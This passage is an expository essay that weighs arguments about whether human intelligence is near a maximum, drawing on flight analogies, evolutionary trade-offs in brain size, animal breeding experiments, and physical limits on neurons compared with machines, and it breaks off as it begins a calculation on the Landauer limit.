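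Repair and reproduction are valuable, but they are not part of flying, and a bird has to carry the organs for them wherever it goes. Landing and manoeuvring clearly are part of flying, and the best aircraft for carrying freight is far worse at both than a sparrow. No aircraft is better than birds at everything, so in the terms of the earlier comparison between a human and two machines, no aircraft dominates birds.

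In his essay on The Technium, Kelly calls a propeller on a fixed wing "alien flying", because nothing in biology flies that way. He expects artificial minds to be alien in the same sense, and thinks we will want to call them smarter when they solve problems we can't, although they are just different. He adds that after 200 years of industry, machines as a group beat people at every physical feat, such as running or lifting, but no single machine beats an average person at all of them.

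A machine can be both different and superior, however. An aeroplane that carries a hundred tonnes is better than a swan at carrying things because it works differently. If Kelly accepts that alien minds will solve problems we can't, he must also accept that they exceed us at solving those problems. For particular abilities, this is enough to refute the claim that the human level is a limit.

Flight supports Kelly's prediction that no single machine will outdo us at everything. After more than 120 years of powered flight, many aircraft beat birds at something, but none beats them at everything. Aeroplanes are therefore no precedent for a superintelligence that outdoes us at everything. This is weak evidence, though, because hardly anyone has wanted an aircraft that general. Airlines, for example, don't need jets that can perch. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make single systems that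 can do many kinds of work.

### Does flight show how hard the next step is?

Even if higher intelligence is possible, building it might be extremely difficult. Two people have used flight to reach nearly opposite conclusions about this.

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the brain's complexity, mystery and efficiency are almost no evidence that AI with an enormous effect on the world will be hard to build. Evolution typically produces complex, mysterious and efficient things, even where a simple and wasteful design would serve human purposes almost as well or better. For example, an aeroplane's wing is far simpler than a bird's but can carry more weight.

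His argument has the same form as Carter's story about the barn, where a small trap would catch a mouse whichever theory was true. If the chance of finding a complicated brain is 99 per cent when AI is hard to build and 95 per cent when it is easy, finding one favours "hard" by 99 to 95, or about 1.04 to 1. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should then put the chance of "hard" at about 51 per cent.

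If Kokotajlo is right about what evolution typically produces, this is a good reply to people who infer difficulty from complexity. But the person in the example still thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that AI is hard to build. The reply only rebuts one argument for difficulty, so Kokotajlo needs other evidence to show that a simple design would work. He was also writing about how soon such AI might arrive, so his argument does not directly show where the highest level of intelligence is.

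The roboticist Rodney Brooks is much less hopeful about the methods that researchers now use. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI* (2020), he compares AI before the 2010s to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning, the training of large neural networks, to the engine that made powered flight possible. He expects deep learning to change the world as much as aeroplanes did. But he compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which no aeroplane will ever do, even after another hundred years of improvements. Getting there takes rockets, which work on different principles.

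Brooks adds that nobody knows how deep our "gravity well" is, meaning how hard it is to escape from where we are. He points out that the Earth's size matters greatly for real rockets. The speed needed to orbit just above a planet's surface is proportional to the planet's diameter if its density stays the same. For the Earth it is about 7.8 km a second. A rocket that expels its exhaust at 4 km a second must start with about 7 times the mass it delivers (e^(7.8/4)), even without air resistance and other launch losses. The figure would be about 49 on a planet twice as wide (e^(15.6/4)) and about 2,400 on one four times as wide, where chemical rockets would be practically useless. Brooks says that two hundred years ago nobody could have shown which of these situations we were in.

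The comparison is a useful warning against treating progress so far as proof that the same methods will reach the human level, but it is less convincing as a forecast. Brooks says that he held his belief first and then looked for an analogy to fit it, so the analogy explains his view but adds little evidence for it. One of his readers objected that there is only empty space between the Earth and the Moon, whereas there are many useful abilities between early AI and the human level. An aeroplane that flies twice as high is hardly any nearer to landing on the Moon, but an AI system that learns to do twice as many human tasks has covered part of the distance. Systems based on deep learning have covered a good deal of it since 2020. Brooks could still be right that some remaining abilities need a new principle.

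Brooks's analogy doesn't support the claim that the human level is a limit. He expects human-level machines to be a very long way off, but he doesn't suggest that the Moon is the farthest place anyone could reach. People landed on the Moon only 66 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, which a critic of aeroplanes could easily have failed to predict.

### Nature's best and the best possible

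The comparison with flight refutes the general rule that the best example in nature must be close to the best possible, because the Antonov is a clear exception. The limit claim relies on this rule if its only support is that no known species is more intelligent than humans.

However, nature's best is sometimes very close to the limit of what is possible. Rod cells in the human eye can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light, so no detector could respond to less. The comparison between birds and aeroplanes therefore doesn't show that machines can exceed every natural ability. Human intelligence might be like the weight of birds, which a different design could greatly exceed, or like the sensitivity of rod cells, which no design could improve. We can tell which of these abilities could be exceeded only because we have theories of lift and light.

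Birds showed that something could fly, just as humans show that something can think, but birds alone could not show that a heavy flying machine was possible. To show that, people had to find an engine with enough power for its weight and a wing that would carry the machine. An argument that machines can surpass human intelligence needs the same kind of evidence, about what brains lack and what machines could add.

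## Why did evolution not make humans more intelligent?

Evolution is an obvious place to look for what brains lack, but the fossil record seems at first to support the limit claim. Over about three million years, the brains of our ancestors tripled in volume, from roughly 450 cubic centimetres in the australopithecines, early relatives of ours that walked upright, to about 1,350 today. Yet some skulls from about 300,000 years ago already fall within the modern range. A defender of the limit claim can argue as follows:

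1. Intelligence gave our ancestors great advantages, such as better tools and better planning.
2. Natural selection therefore favoured it, and had millions of years to increase it.
3. Brains nevertheless stopped growing.
4. So extra intelligence must have stopped being useful, which suggests that we are at or near the highest level worth having.

This argument is better than just pointing out that no known species is more intelligent than we are, because it relies on a trend that levelled off.

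The third step, however, concerns brain size, which is a poor guide to intelligence within our species. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) reports a correlation of about 0.33 between people's brain size and their cognitive ability, so differences in size account for only about 11 per cent of the variation in ability (0.33²). Intelligence could have kept rising through changes in wiring that leave no trace in a skull.

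The fourth step is even weaker. Selection stops increasing a trait when the disadvantages of a further increase outweigh the advantages, and this can happen even though more of the trait would bring more benefit.

### Why selection favours fitness and not intelligence

Natural selection favours fitness, or success in leaving descendants. Intelligence spreads only if it adds more to fitness than it takes away. Suppose that a brain of size x, where the human brain has size 1, adds 2√x to fitness but takes away c for each unit of size. Its net contribution to fitness is 2√x − cx, which is greatest when x = 1/c².

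| Brain size | Benefit | Benefit minus cost, if c = 1 | Benefit minus cost, if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.91 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 2.00 | **1.00** | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 0.83 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.00 | **2.00** |
| 6 | 4.90 | −1.10 | 1.90 |

If c is 1, selection stops at size 1, although a brain twice as large would bring 41 per cent more benefit. If c halves, the best size is four times as large. Nobody knows the real curve, but a biologist who saw only that growth had stopped at 1 could not tell whether a larger brain would bring no further benefit or just too little to outweigh its drawbacks.

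*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) gives several reasons why a useful increase in intelligence may fail to spread. Greater intelligence can require more energy or a longer childhood. Animals that die young have little time to benefit from what they learn. Much of natural selection, such as the ongoing contest between immune systems and parasites, also has nothing to do with intelligence.

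Learning ability can even decline when its benefits no longer outweigh its drawbacks. Zimmer (2014) describes an experiment in which the biologists Brian Hollis and Tadeusz Kawecki forced male fruit flies into monogamy, so they no longer had to search for mates and fight off rivals. After a few dozen generations, the flies were worse at learning. Flies that adapted to poor food also lost some of their learning ability, according to *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008). *The quick are the dead* reports that, among pheasants released into the wild, those that were slow to reverse a learned association lived longer.

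### Breeding flies and fish for intelligence

Breeding experiments give more direct evidence of the drawbacks of intelligence. Frédéric Mery and Kawecki let fruit flies lay eggs on two fruit-flavoured jellies, one of which contained bitter quinine. Some hours later they offered the flies both flavours without quinine, and bred the next generation from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered which flavour had been bitter therefore left more offspring. From about the fifteenth generation, the flies were clearly better at avoiding that flavour.

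In 2003 Mery and Kawecki reported that larvae from the fast-learning lines did worse than larvae from unselected lines when they had to compete for food. This was true whether or not the larvae ever used their ability to learn. Kawecki and other colleagues later studied the trade-off from the opposite direction, using flies bred for long life. These flies learned almost 40 per cent less well than normal when young, though the difference disappeared with age (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008, *Learning ability and longevity*).

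Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues bred guppies for the size of their brains. They started with 75 pairs in each of three groups, and selected like this, as *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* explains:

1. Each pair produced at least two clutches of young.
2. The researchers killed the parents and weighed their brains, allowing for body size.
3. They used the young of the largest-brained quarter of pairs to start a large-brained line, and those of the smallest-brained quarter to start a small-brained line.
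4. In each later generation, they bred from the 30 most extreme pairs in each line.

The large-brained lines soon had brains about 9 per cent bigger than the small-brained ones, according to Scientific American. Large-brained females did much better at a task of telling numbers apart, though large-brained males did not. But the large-brained fish had smaller guts, by 20 per cent in males and 8 per cent in females, and 19 per cent fewer offspring. *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size* reports that the gap in brain size had reached 13.6 per cent by the fourth generation, so 9 per cent was not a limit.

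These drawbacks are probably larger than an ordinary guppy would face for the same improvement, because the researchers compared fish bred for large brains with fish bred for small ones. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* found that larger brains also helped females outside the laboratory test, by improving their survival alongside predators.

The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the guppies' larger brains had caused their better learning. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, the anthropologist Leslie Aiello was wary of extending the result to other species and wanted to see similar work on mammals such as mice.

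The disadvantages of learning also vary. In *What are the costs of learning?*, parasitic wasps bred to learn quickly lived as long as unselected wasps and had as many offspring. Their learning ability declined towards normal once selection ended, which suggests a disadvantage too small to show up in the other measurements.

A few generations of breeding were enough to raise these animals' intelligence, so none of them was close to the highest level its species could reach. This is good evidence that a stable level of intelligence in nature need not be a maximum. It is weaker evidence about humans, because flies and guppies start from a much lower level and nobody has run such an experiment on people.

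### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Bostrom and Sandberg offer a method for cases like this. They were writing about drugs and genetic changes that might improve people, and they pose what they call the evolutionary optimality challenge: if this change would be an improvement, why have we not already evolved it? They accept three kinds of answer:

- **Changed trade-offs:** the change would have cost too much in the conditions in which we evolved, but conditions are now different.
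- **Value discordance:** the change is good by our standards but does not increase fitness.
- **Evolutionary restrictions:** the change would have increased fitness, but evolution could not produce it or has not had time to.

If no answer fits, Bostrom and Sandberg think we should suspect a hidden drawback. It therefore isn't enough for an optimist to say that clever engineers have foresight that evolution lacks. We can likewise ask anyone who expects machines to surpass us why brains aren't already more intelligent, if greater intelligence is possible.

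### Changed trade-offs

The brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, or 400 kilocalories a day for someone who uses 2,000. If energy use rose in line with size, a brain 50 per cent larger would need another 200 kilocalories a day, about as much as a chocolate bar provides. Few people in a rich country would notice this extra need, but it could have killed a forager in a bad season. Bostrom and Sandberg conclude that interventions which modestly increased brain growth or mental energy would pass their test, although any particular drug might still have side effects.

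The trade-off changes much more for a machine. It doesn't have to find its own food, fight infections or carry its hardware around, and it can use as much electricity as its owners will pay for. Electricity still costs money, so trade-offs remain, but the price is different, which changes the best size in the simple model above.

### Does childbirth limit the brain?

Birth may also have limited brain size. In 1960 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn argued that walking upright favours a narrow pelvis while a large-brained baby needs a wide one, a conflict he called the "obstetrical dilemma". He thought human babies are born early so that their heads can fit through the pelvis. A human newborn's brain is 28 per cent the size of its mother's, compared with an average of 43 per cent for other primates, according to *Take it to the limit*.

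Holly Dunsworth and her colleagues proposed instead that birth comes when the mother can no longer supply enough energy for the growing fetus. *Squatting, pelvic morphology and a reconsideration of childbirth difficulties* summarises their case. Human pregnancies are longer than we expect from the mother's size, and our newborns have larger brains and bodies than those of our closest relatives. Anna Warrener also found in experiments that women, who have slightly wider pelvises, walk as efficiently as men.

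There is still evidence that the pelvis matters. *Organ Size and Metabolic Rate Co‐Vary with Dimensions of the Obstetric Pelvis* cites a large study of British volunteers in which people with wider birth canals walked more slowly and had more hip arthritis. Those with narrower birth canals had fewer pelvic floor disorders but more obstructed labours and emergency caesareans. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* accepts that human pregnancy is not unusually short, but denies that this refutes the dilemma. The two explanations can both be true. As *Humans as inverted bats* points out, a shortage of energy may explain what triggers birth, while opposing pressures on the pelvis explain why it evolved to be such a tight fit.

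Which explanation is right hardly matters to the claim that the human level is a limit, because both describe a limit on brain size at birth, and a brain can grow much larger after birth. A newborn brain of 380 cubic centimetres grows to about 1,360 at the human ratio of newborn to adult brain size, but would reach only about 880 at the average ratio for other primates. *Dynamic finite-element simulations reveal early origin of complex human birth pattern* used computer models of three fossil pelvises to argue that australopithecines probably already had roughly the human ratio. If so, a tight birth canal did not stop adult brains from tripling in size during later evolution.

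More growth after birth would have meant a longer childhood, which was much more dangerous for foragers than it is now. Machines are not limited by a mother's body, the birth canal or the risk of predators during childhood.

### Trade-offs within thinking

Some trade-offs would remain even if energy were unlimited and birth were easy. For example, too much concentration can be as bad as too little. Suppose that a forager who spends t minutes at a bush picks a fraction 1 − e^(−0.6t) of its berries, and that the next bush is five minutes away. The forager does best by leaving after about 2.9 minutes, which brings in about 0.104 bushes' worth of berries per minute. A more persistent forager who stays for ten minutes picks almost all the berries but averages only 0.067, about a third less.

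Drugs that sharpen attention seem to show a similar pattern, helping weaker performers more than stronger ones. In 2005 Randall, Shneerson and File found that modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, improved performance only among volunteers with lower IQs. Amphetamines have raised the scores of weaker performers on a word-association test and lowered those of stronger ones.

Improving one ability can also damage another. The psychologist Alexander Luria described a man called Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit. He complained that he was bad at remembering faces because he noticed how much they changed with every expression. Perhaps remembering everything made it harder for him to pick out what mattered.

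These examples are a good reason to doubt that more memory or more focus is always better, but they are less convincing as evidence of a limit on intelligence. The forager stayed too long, and a more intelligent forager would know when to leave. A machine might store everything and use a separate program to select what is relevant, or concentrate for longer on some problems than on others. Selection and switching also take effort, so the trade-off could return at a higher level, but there is no obvious reason for that to be the human level.

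### Value discordance

Some abilities that people value highly did little to help our ancestors reproduce. Hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to five or ten, so a talent for calculus would have brought them few extra children. This is a good explanation of why we are not better at mathematics. Bostrom and Sandberg add that in many modern societies people with higher IQs tend to have fewer children, so even now selection may not favour the abilities that schools and employers reward.

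This answer is a reason to be cautious about enhancing human intelligence. If a pill improved mathematical ability and we couldn't see how it might have reduced our ancestors' fitness, it might be doing harm we hadn't noticed. If we could identify the drawback, we could decide whether to accept it.

With machines, developers choose what to reward. They can train a system to solve problems and discard every version that does worse, and the system doesn't have to reproduce. But developers also want products that are cheap, fast and pleasant to use, so machine intelligence might level off where customers would no longer pay for more. This economic limit would fall at the human level only if nobody wanted better work than people can do.

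### Evolutionary restrictions

Evolution cannot make some improvements at all. Cells build with proteins, in water, using weak chemical forces, so no animal has diamond teeth. Bostrom and Sandberg think it similarly unlikely that brains could have evolved fast silicon chips, however useful those would have been. But they add that if evolution could have achieved the same effect by other means, we still have to explain why it did not. Even if evolution could not have made chips, that doesn't explain why we don't have better brains made of ordinary cells.

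Evolution can also get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse although a large one would help. The appendix may be an example. It can become fatally infected, but a slightly smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so selection can't easily eliminate it. A surgeon can remove it all at once. Brains may be stuck at similar local optima. An engineer who starts from scratch doesn't inherit these, but can get stuck at others.

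Finally, evolution is slow. If a gene increases fitness by a fraction s, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of about 1 + s in each generation. The gene therefore takes about 9.2/s generations to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it. That is 92 generations, or 2,300 years, for an advantage of 10 per cent, and 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, for an advantage of 0.1 per cent. Bostrom and Sandberg, who give these figures, describe the gene as recessive, but the figures fit a gene that helps even in a single copy. A recessive gene would take far longer. Developers, by contrast, can copy an improvement to every machine of the same type within hours.

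Bostrom and Sandberg recognise that restrictions are the hardest of the three answers to use well, because evolution has often achieved with primitive materials what engineers still can't. Changed trade-offs and value discordance are safer answers because they don't depend on engineers being better designers than evolution.

### Do groups hold intelligence down?

Miles argues in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024) that natural intelligence has two ceilings. The lower one comes from living in groups. Clever animals are better at cheating one another, and cheating breaks groups up. Wildebeest move in tens of thousands, while the cleverer baboons live in groups of up to a couple of hundred, and chimpanzees rarely in groups of more than a hundred. Intelligence therefore settles at a level that keeps the group stable.

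Miles thinks humans got past this ceiling when language and shared ideas replaced family ties in holding groups together. But from then on, in his view, culture stopped natural selection from acting on intelligence, which set the upper ceiling. He concludes that no species anywhere will ever be more intelligent than humans, and that aliens would have an average IQ of around 100.

The lower ceiling is hard to reconcile with another of Miles's claims, that selection among individuals nearly always beats selection among groups. If so, a clever cheat would leave more offspring than its honest neighbours, and its cleverness would spread even as the group suffered. Intelligence would be held down only if cheats lost more from the break-up of their groups than they gained by cheating. This may happen, but the small size of chimpanzee groups doesn't prove it.

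Even if Miles is right, his argument is about what is stable, and many possible things are unstable. Peacocks would be better off with shorter tails, but peahens prefer long ones, so a short-tailed male would leave no young. A breeder who chose the mates could still produce short-tailed peacocks. Similarly, developers could build a machine more intelligent than an ape could be in any stable group. Miles limits his conclusion to what arises "naturally". When he turns to AI, he worries that it will lack compassion but gives no reason why it could not be more intelligent than us.

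His upper ceiling is not really a ceiling either. If selection stopped acting on intelligence when culture began, our intelligence stayed roughly where it was then. We would therefore have about the minimum intelligence a species needs to start a culture, rather than the maximum a species can have.

### Are humans near the minimum for a civilisation?

Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He suggests that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that we filled the role because we got there first. If intelligence rises slowly and civilisation begins soon after a species becomes capable of it, the first species to build one will be only just intelligent enough.

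The fossil evidence for this is mixed. If people had brains of modern size 300,000 years ago and began farming about 12,000 years ago, the delay before civilisation was about 288,000 years. That is only 4 per cent of the seven million years or so since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But it is also more than 11,000 generations, which is long enough for selection to spread a gene with an advantage of just 0.1 per cent through half the population.

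Perhaps people were intelligent enough all along and lacked something else, such as a stable climate or enough accumulated knowledge. Farming began independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, among peoples who had lived apart for much longer. A change in climate explains this better than the same mental improvement arising separately in each place. If people were already intelligent enough, we may be somewhat above the minimum. Alternatively, brains may have continued to improve without getting larger. The shape of the human braincase kept changing until some time in the last 100,000 years, but nobody knows how this affected intelligence.

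In 2024 the geneticists Ali Akbari, David Reich and their colleagues compared DNA from the skeletons of 8,433 people who lived in western Eurasia during the past 14,000 years with DNA from 6,510 living people. They found 347 places in the genome where selection had very probably acted. Gene variants that are now associated with higher intelligence scores and more years of schooling had become more common. This is some evidence against Miles's claim that culture ended selection, and against the idea that evolution had already brought intelligence to a maximum.

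These findings do not show that ancient farmers were steadily becoming more intelligent. Akbari and his colleagues warn that researchers measured these links in modern industrial societies, and that the variants may have spread because of some other effect. The study also covers only one part of the world. An earlier claim of this kind did not hold up well. Two studies in 2005 reported that new variants of two genes involved in brain development had spread rapidly, one within the last 37,000 years and the other within the last 5,800. Later researchers found no link between these variants and either brain size or IQ.

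Bostrom's "stupidest possible" is therefore too strong, but his suggestion that we are nearer the minimum than the maximum is plausible. The timing argument gives a reason to expect the first civilised species to be fairly close to the minimum, and no comparable argument places it close to the maximum. We cannot infer from the timing argument how far away the maximum is.

### What can we infer from having evolved at all?

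Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec have argued that since evolution, a blind process, produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to do so too. Shulman and Bostrom object that this ignores an observation selection effect. Whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, everyone who asks how often it evolves lives on a planet where it did. We therefore can't easily infer from our own existence which is true.

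How much this matters depends on a dispute about probability. If we reason as random members of a reference class, as Bostrom proposes, our existence fits both theories equally well. Some philosophers add that we should favour theories on which more observers exist. On that view, easy evolution starts with an advantage of 10^1000 to 1, which would overwhelm almost any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people find this conclusion objectionable, and they look for evidence that doesn't depend on that view.

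Some evidence about how likely intelligence was to evolve comes from abilities that evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses now have good memories and use tools. Crows and elephants also became clever separately from us. Intelligence must have arisen among our own ancestors, or we would not be here to study it, but this selection effect does not guarantee that anything like it arose elsewhere. So the steps from a simple nervous system to a crow's brain were probably not extraordinarily unlikely, unless the shared ancestor already had some rare feature that made them possible.

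The other source is timing. Suppose that intelligence required n steps, each so improbable that it would usually take longer than the period in which the Earth can support life. The chance of completing them all within a time t is proportional to tⁿ. If the Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and we appeared after 4.4 billion, the chance of finishing that early, given that the steps were completed while the Earth was habitable, is (4.4/5.5)ⁿ. This is about 21 per cent for seven steps and about 1 per cent for twenty. So there were probably few such steps, and Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one of them occurred in the six million years since our line split from that of chimpanzees.

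Because of the selection effect, the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth is weaker evidence that it is easy to build. The effect also weakens one argument for a limit, that human-level intelligence must be close to the maximum because it evolved only once. Humans have wiped out many species and taken over the role of tool-user, so the first species to reach this level may prevent others from following.

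This selection effect also affects the opening argument. Any civilisation that studied its own past would find that its ancestors' intelligence rose to its own level and no further, because the record ends with the people studying it. We would see this wherever the ceiling was. But the selection effect does not explain the long period without much growth in brain size, so that period is the part of the record that provides real evidence.

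### How much does the halt in brain growth prove?

The halt in brain growth is fairly good evidence that the drawbacks of larger brains outweighed the benefits for foragers with bodies like ours. It is much weaker evidence that greater intelligence is impossible, because those drawbacks could have stopped brain growth even if intelligence had no upper limit.

The halt in brain growth is weak evidence for a ceiling at the human level, and how weak depends on how likely the drawbacks of larger brains were to stop growth on their own. Someone might start with a 10 per cent belief in such a ceiling and assume that it would certainly have stopped growth. The halt should then raise that belief to about 12 per cent if the drawbacks alone had an 80 per cent chance of stopping growth, or to about 36 per cent if they had a 20 per cent chance. The brain's high energy use, the dangers of a long childhood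 and the experiments on flies and guppies all support the higher figure for the drawbacks, although the wasps show that the drawbacks of learning are sometimes small.

Even if there is a limit to how intelligent brains can be, it might not apply to machines. Evolution could have reached a limit on what neurons can do, as it did on how heavy a flying bird can be, and a machine without neurons might avoid it. Anyone who argues that the limit also applies to machines would have to find a cause that brains and computers share.

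## Do the physical limits on brains apply to machines?

The physics of sending signals could limit both brains and computers. In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the journalist Douglas Fox asks whether physics prevents any brain built from neurons from becoming much more intelligent than ours. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin told him that "Information, noise and energy are inextricably linked", and Fox points out that the same link constrains radios and computer chips. If this link limited thinking to about the human level, machines might be limited to that level too.

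### Energy, wiring, delay and noise

Neurons send electrical pulses along thin fibres called axons. A brain could become more powerful by having more neurons, faster axons or smaller parts, but each change causes problems elsewhere.

Brains are limited partly by their energy supply. Communication uses about 80 per cent of the energy consumed by the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Laughlin and Sejnowski (2003) report in *Communication in Neuronal Networks* that the energy supply allows each neuron in the human cortex to send less than one pulse a second on average, compared with about five in a rat. Most of our neurons must therefore be inactive most of the time.

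More neurons also need more wiring. Suppose the grey matter, where neurons do most of their processing, doubles in volume. If the number of long-distance axons doubles too, and each has to be 1.26 times as long (the cube root of 2) to cross the larger brain, the white matter that contains them grows 2.52 times. Laughlin and Sejnowski report slightly slower growth across 59 species of mammal, with white matter increasing as the 1.23 power of grey matter. At that rate, ten times as much grey matter needs 17 times as much white matter, which would raise white matter's share of the human cortex from 44 per cent to about 57 per cent.

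Signals take longer to cross a larger brain, and more than 100 times as long in an elephant as in a honeybee. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and raises its speed by only about 40 per cent. To cross a brain twice as wide in the same time, signals would have to travel twice as fast, which would require axons four times as wide. Each millimetre of axon would then use four times as much energy and fill sixteen times as much space, which would push the parts of the brain even farther apart.

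Thinner axons save space and energy, but they misfire more often. A pulse starts when tiny valves in the axon's wall, called ion channels, open and let charged atoms through. Heat also makes them open at random. In a thick axon the random openings average out, but in a very thin one a single valve can set off a false pulse. Faisal and Laughlin (2007), in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, modelled an axon 0.2 micrometres wide, the average width of one common type of fibre in the cerebellum. It produced about one false pulse a second, and its pulses lost about a quarter of their information over two millimetres, partly because their timing drifted. Below 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres, false pulses become so frequent that communication breaks down, so fibres of this type could shrink by only about half.

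Other ways of improving reliability also take more energy. Stiffer valves would open by accident less often, but they would take more energy to operate. Adding valves also helps, but the signal-to-noise ratio grows only with the square root of their number, so doubling the ratio takes four times as many valves and four times as much energy.

| Change to the brain | What improves | What gets worse |
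|---|---|---|
| More neurons | Processing capacity | Energy use, wiring, delay |
| Thicker axons | Speed, reliability | Energy use, space |
| Thinner axons | Energy use, space | Speed, reliability |
| Fewer long-distance axons | Energy use, space | Communication between distant areas |
| Stiffer ion channels | Reliability | Energy use |

Having fewer long-distance axons may directly reduce intelligence. Fox describes a 2009 brain-scanning study in which people with shorter routes between brain areas tended to have higher IQs.

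All this is good evidence that axons can't get much thinner, but weaker evidence that intelligence has a maximum. Laughlin doubts that brain function has a hard limit like the speed of light. He thinks diminishing returns are more likely, so a better brain would be possible, but each further gain would take more resources.

### Is the human brain the best biological design?

*The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports that the human brain has 86 billion neurons, about as many as we would expect in any primate brain of its size. The count comes from breaking brain tissue down into a liquid and counting the cell nuclei in it. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about ten times as heavy, while a rodent brain would have to be 35 times as heavy. A rodent brain of 1.5 kilograms, roughly the weight of ours, would have only about 12 billion neurons.

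These counts give no sign that primate brains reach a physical limit at our size. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel estimates that a brain needs about 6 kilocalories a day for every billion neurons. If the primate pattern continued, a brain with 100 billion neurons would weigh about 16 per cent more than ours and need another 84 kilocalories a day. She thinks our ancestors could feed so many neurons only because they cooked their food. If so, the food supply limited brain size before the physics of neurons did.

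Some birds have more densely packed neurons than any primate. Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, found that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. A human brain packed as densely would hold about 170 billion neurons. *Bird brains*, a commentary on the study, suggests that the need to stay light enough to fly favoured small, closely packed neurons, which may also communicate faster.

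Nobody knows whether such dense packing would work in a brain as large as ours, since bird brains weigh at most a few tens of grams. Parrots are less intelligent than people, so density alone doesn't determine intelligence. But the human brain is not the best biological design in every respect, and a brain that combined our size with a bird's density might well outperform it.

Fox gives one reason to think there is little room for improvement. Bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have brains that look very different, but the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth says their circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation have the same basic arrangement. A solution that evolution reaches repeatedly may be close to the best available. However, it may only be the best that evolution can make from neurons, and animals that share an arrangement can still differ greatly in how well their brains implement it,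 as birds and rodents do.

### Which of these limits can machines avoid?

Some of these limits don't apply to machines, and others apply at a different point. A machine doesn't have to fit inside a skull, and its owners can supply far more power than a body can. Wiring is still a problem. Laughlin and Sejnowski noted in 2003 that wires filled up to 90 per cent of a computer chip but only 40 to 60 per cent of the brain, perhaps because chips had just a few flat layers of wiring. Brains were better designed in this respect, but engineers could compensate by using more chips.

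Signal delay is much less of a problem for machines than for brains. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second, so a signal takes at least about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light in a glass fibre travels about 300 kilometres in that time, so a machine that wide could send a signal from one side to the other as quickly as a brain does.

Noise affects both brains and machines. When the smallest transistors measured 22 nanometres, Fox warned that at about 10 nanometres a single misplaced atom could make a transistor behave unpredictably. But engineers, unlike evolution, can start again with a new kind of part. Digital machines can also store information with extra bits that let them detect and correct errors.

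Genewein and colleagues list several further advantages that increase with computing power:

- A machine can take in several books in seconds, and can think faster if it has more or faster processors.
- Its working memory can be far larger than a person's.
- It can move to better hardware, even while it is running.
- Its owners can copy it along with everything it has learned, and can pause or restore any copy.
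- Copies can share what they learn. If 1,000 copies each worked on different problems for a day and pooled the results, each might gain almost three years' experience.

The last figure is a maximum, because much of the experience would overlap, and a machine that studies a record of another machine's decisions may learn less than the machine that made them.

Genewein and colleagues think a plateau near the human level is unlikely, at least for large groups of AI systems, because of these advantages and the theory of AIXI. Nothing in the theory implies that machines will stop improving at our level. The researchers expect the highest level machines reach to depend on how far people can increase computing power and how quickly the returns diminish.

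The argument is most convincing for groups of machines. Like the sped-up mind Chalmers imagined, thousands of fast copies of one good artificial scientist could outperform any human research team on many problems. The argument is weaker for a single machine, because more computing power helps only if someone finds a good way to use it.

Machines may have disadvantages too. Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep, abstract models of the world because they can take in and communicate so little information. A machine without this limit might never need to form such models. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human data seems to give machines some grasp of human abstractions, but they don't know whether this is enough.

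### Limits on every possible system

Some limits, such as the speed of light, would apply to any intelligence, whatever it was built from. A machine spread over the whole Earth would have the same problem as the elephant's brain, because a signal would take about a tenth of a second to reach its far side through glass fibre. Its most distant parts could exchange a message and a reply only about five times a second.

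Some problems are also hard for both brains and machines. Suppose the only way to solve a puzzle is to try every combination of yes-or-no choices. Each extra choice doubles the work, so a machine a million times faster than another could handle only about 20 more choices in the same time (2²⁰ is about a million). But such calculations often describe the worst case, and approximate methods frequently do well in practice.

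Experiments also take time. If researchers spend six years of a ten-year project waiting for results, the project would still take six years even if their thinking were infinitely fast. A more intelligent researcher might save some of that time by choosing more informative experiments or replacing some with simulations, but simulations of living bodies and whole economies are often not accurate enough for this.

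No person or machine can measure anything with perfect precision, so some things are unpredictable for any mind. These limits rule out an all-knowing machine. They would keep machines near the human level on a particular task if people already did that task almost as well as possible, but there is no reason to expect this of every task.

### How far is the brain from the Landauer limit?

The Landauer limit, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, is the least energy that it takes to erase one bit of information. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020) gives it as kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. For the brain, the calculation goes like this:

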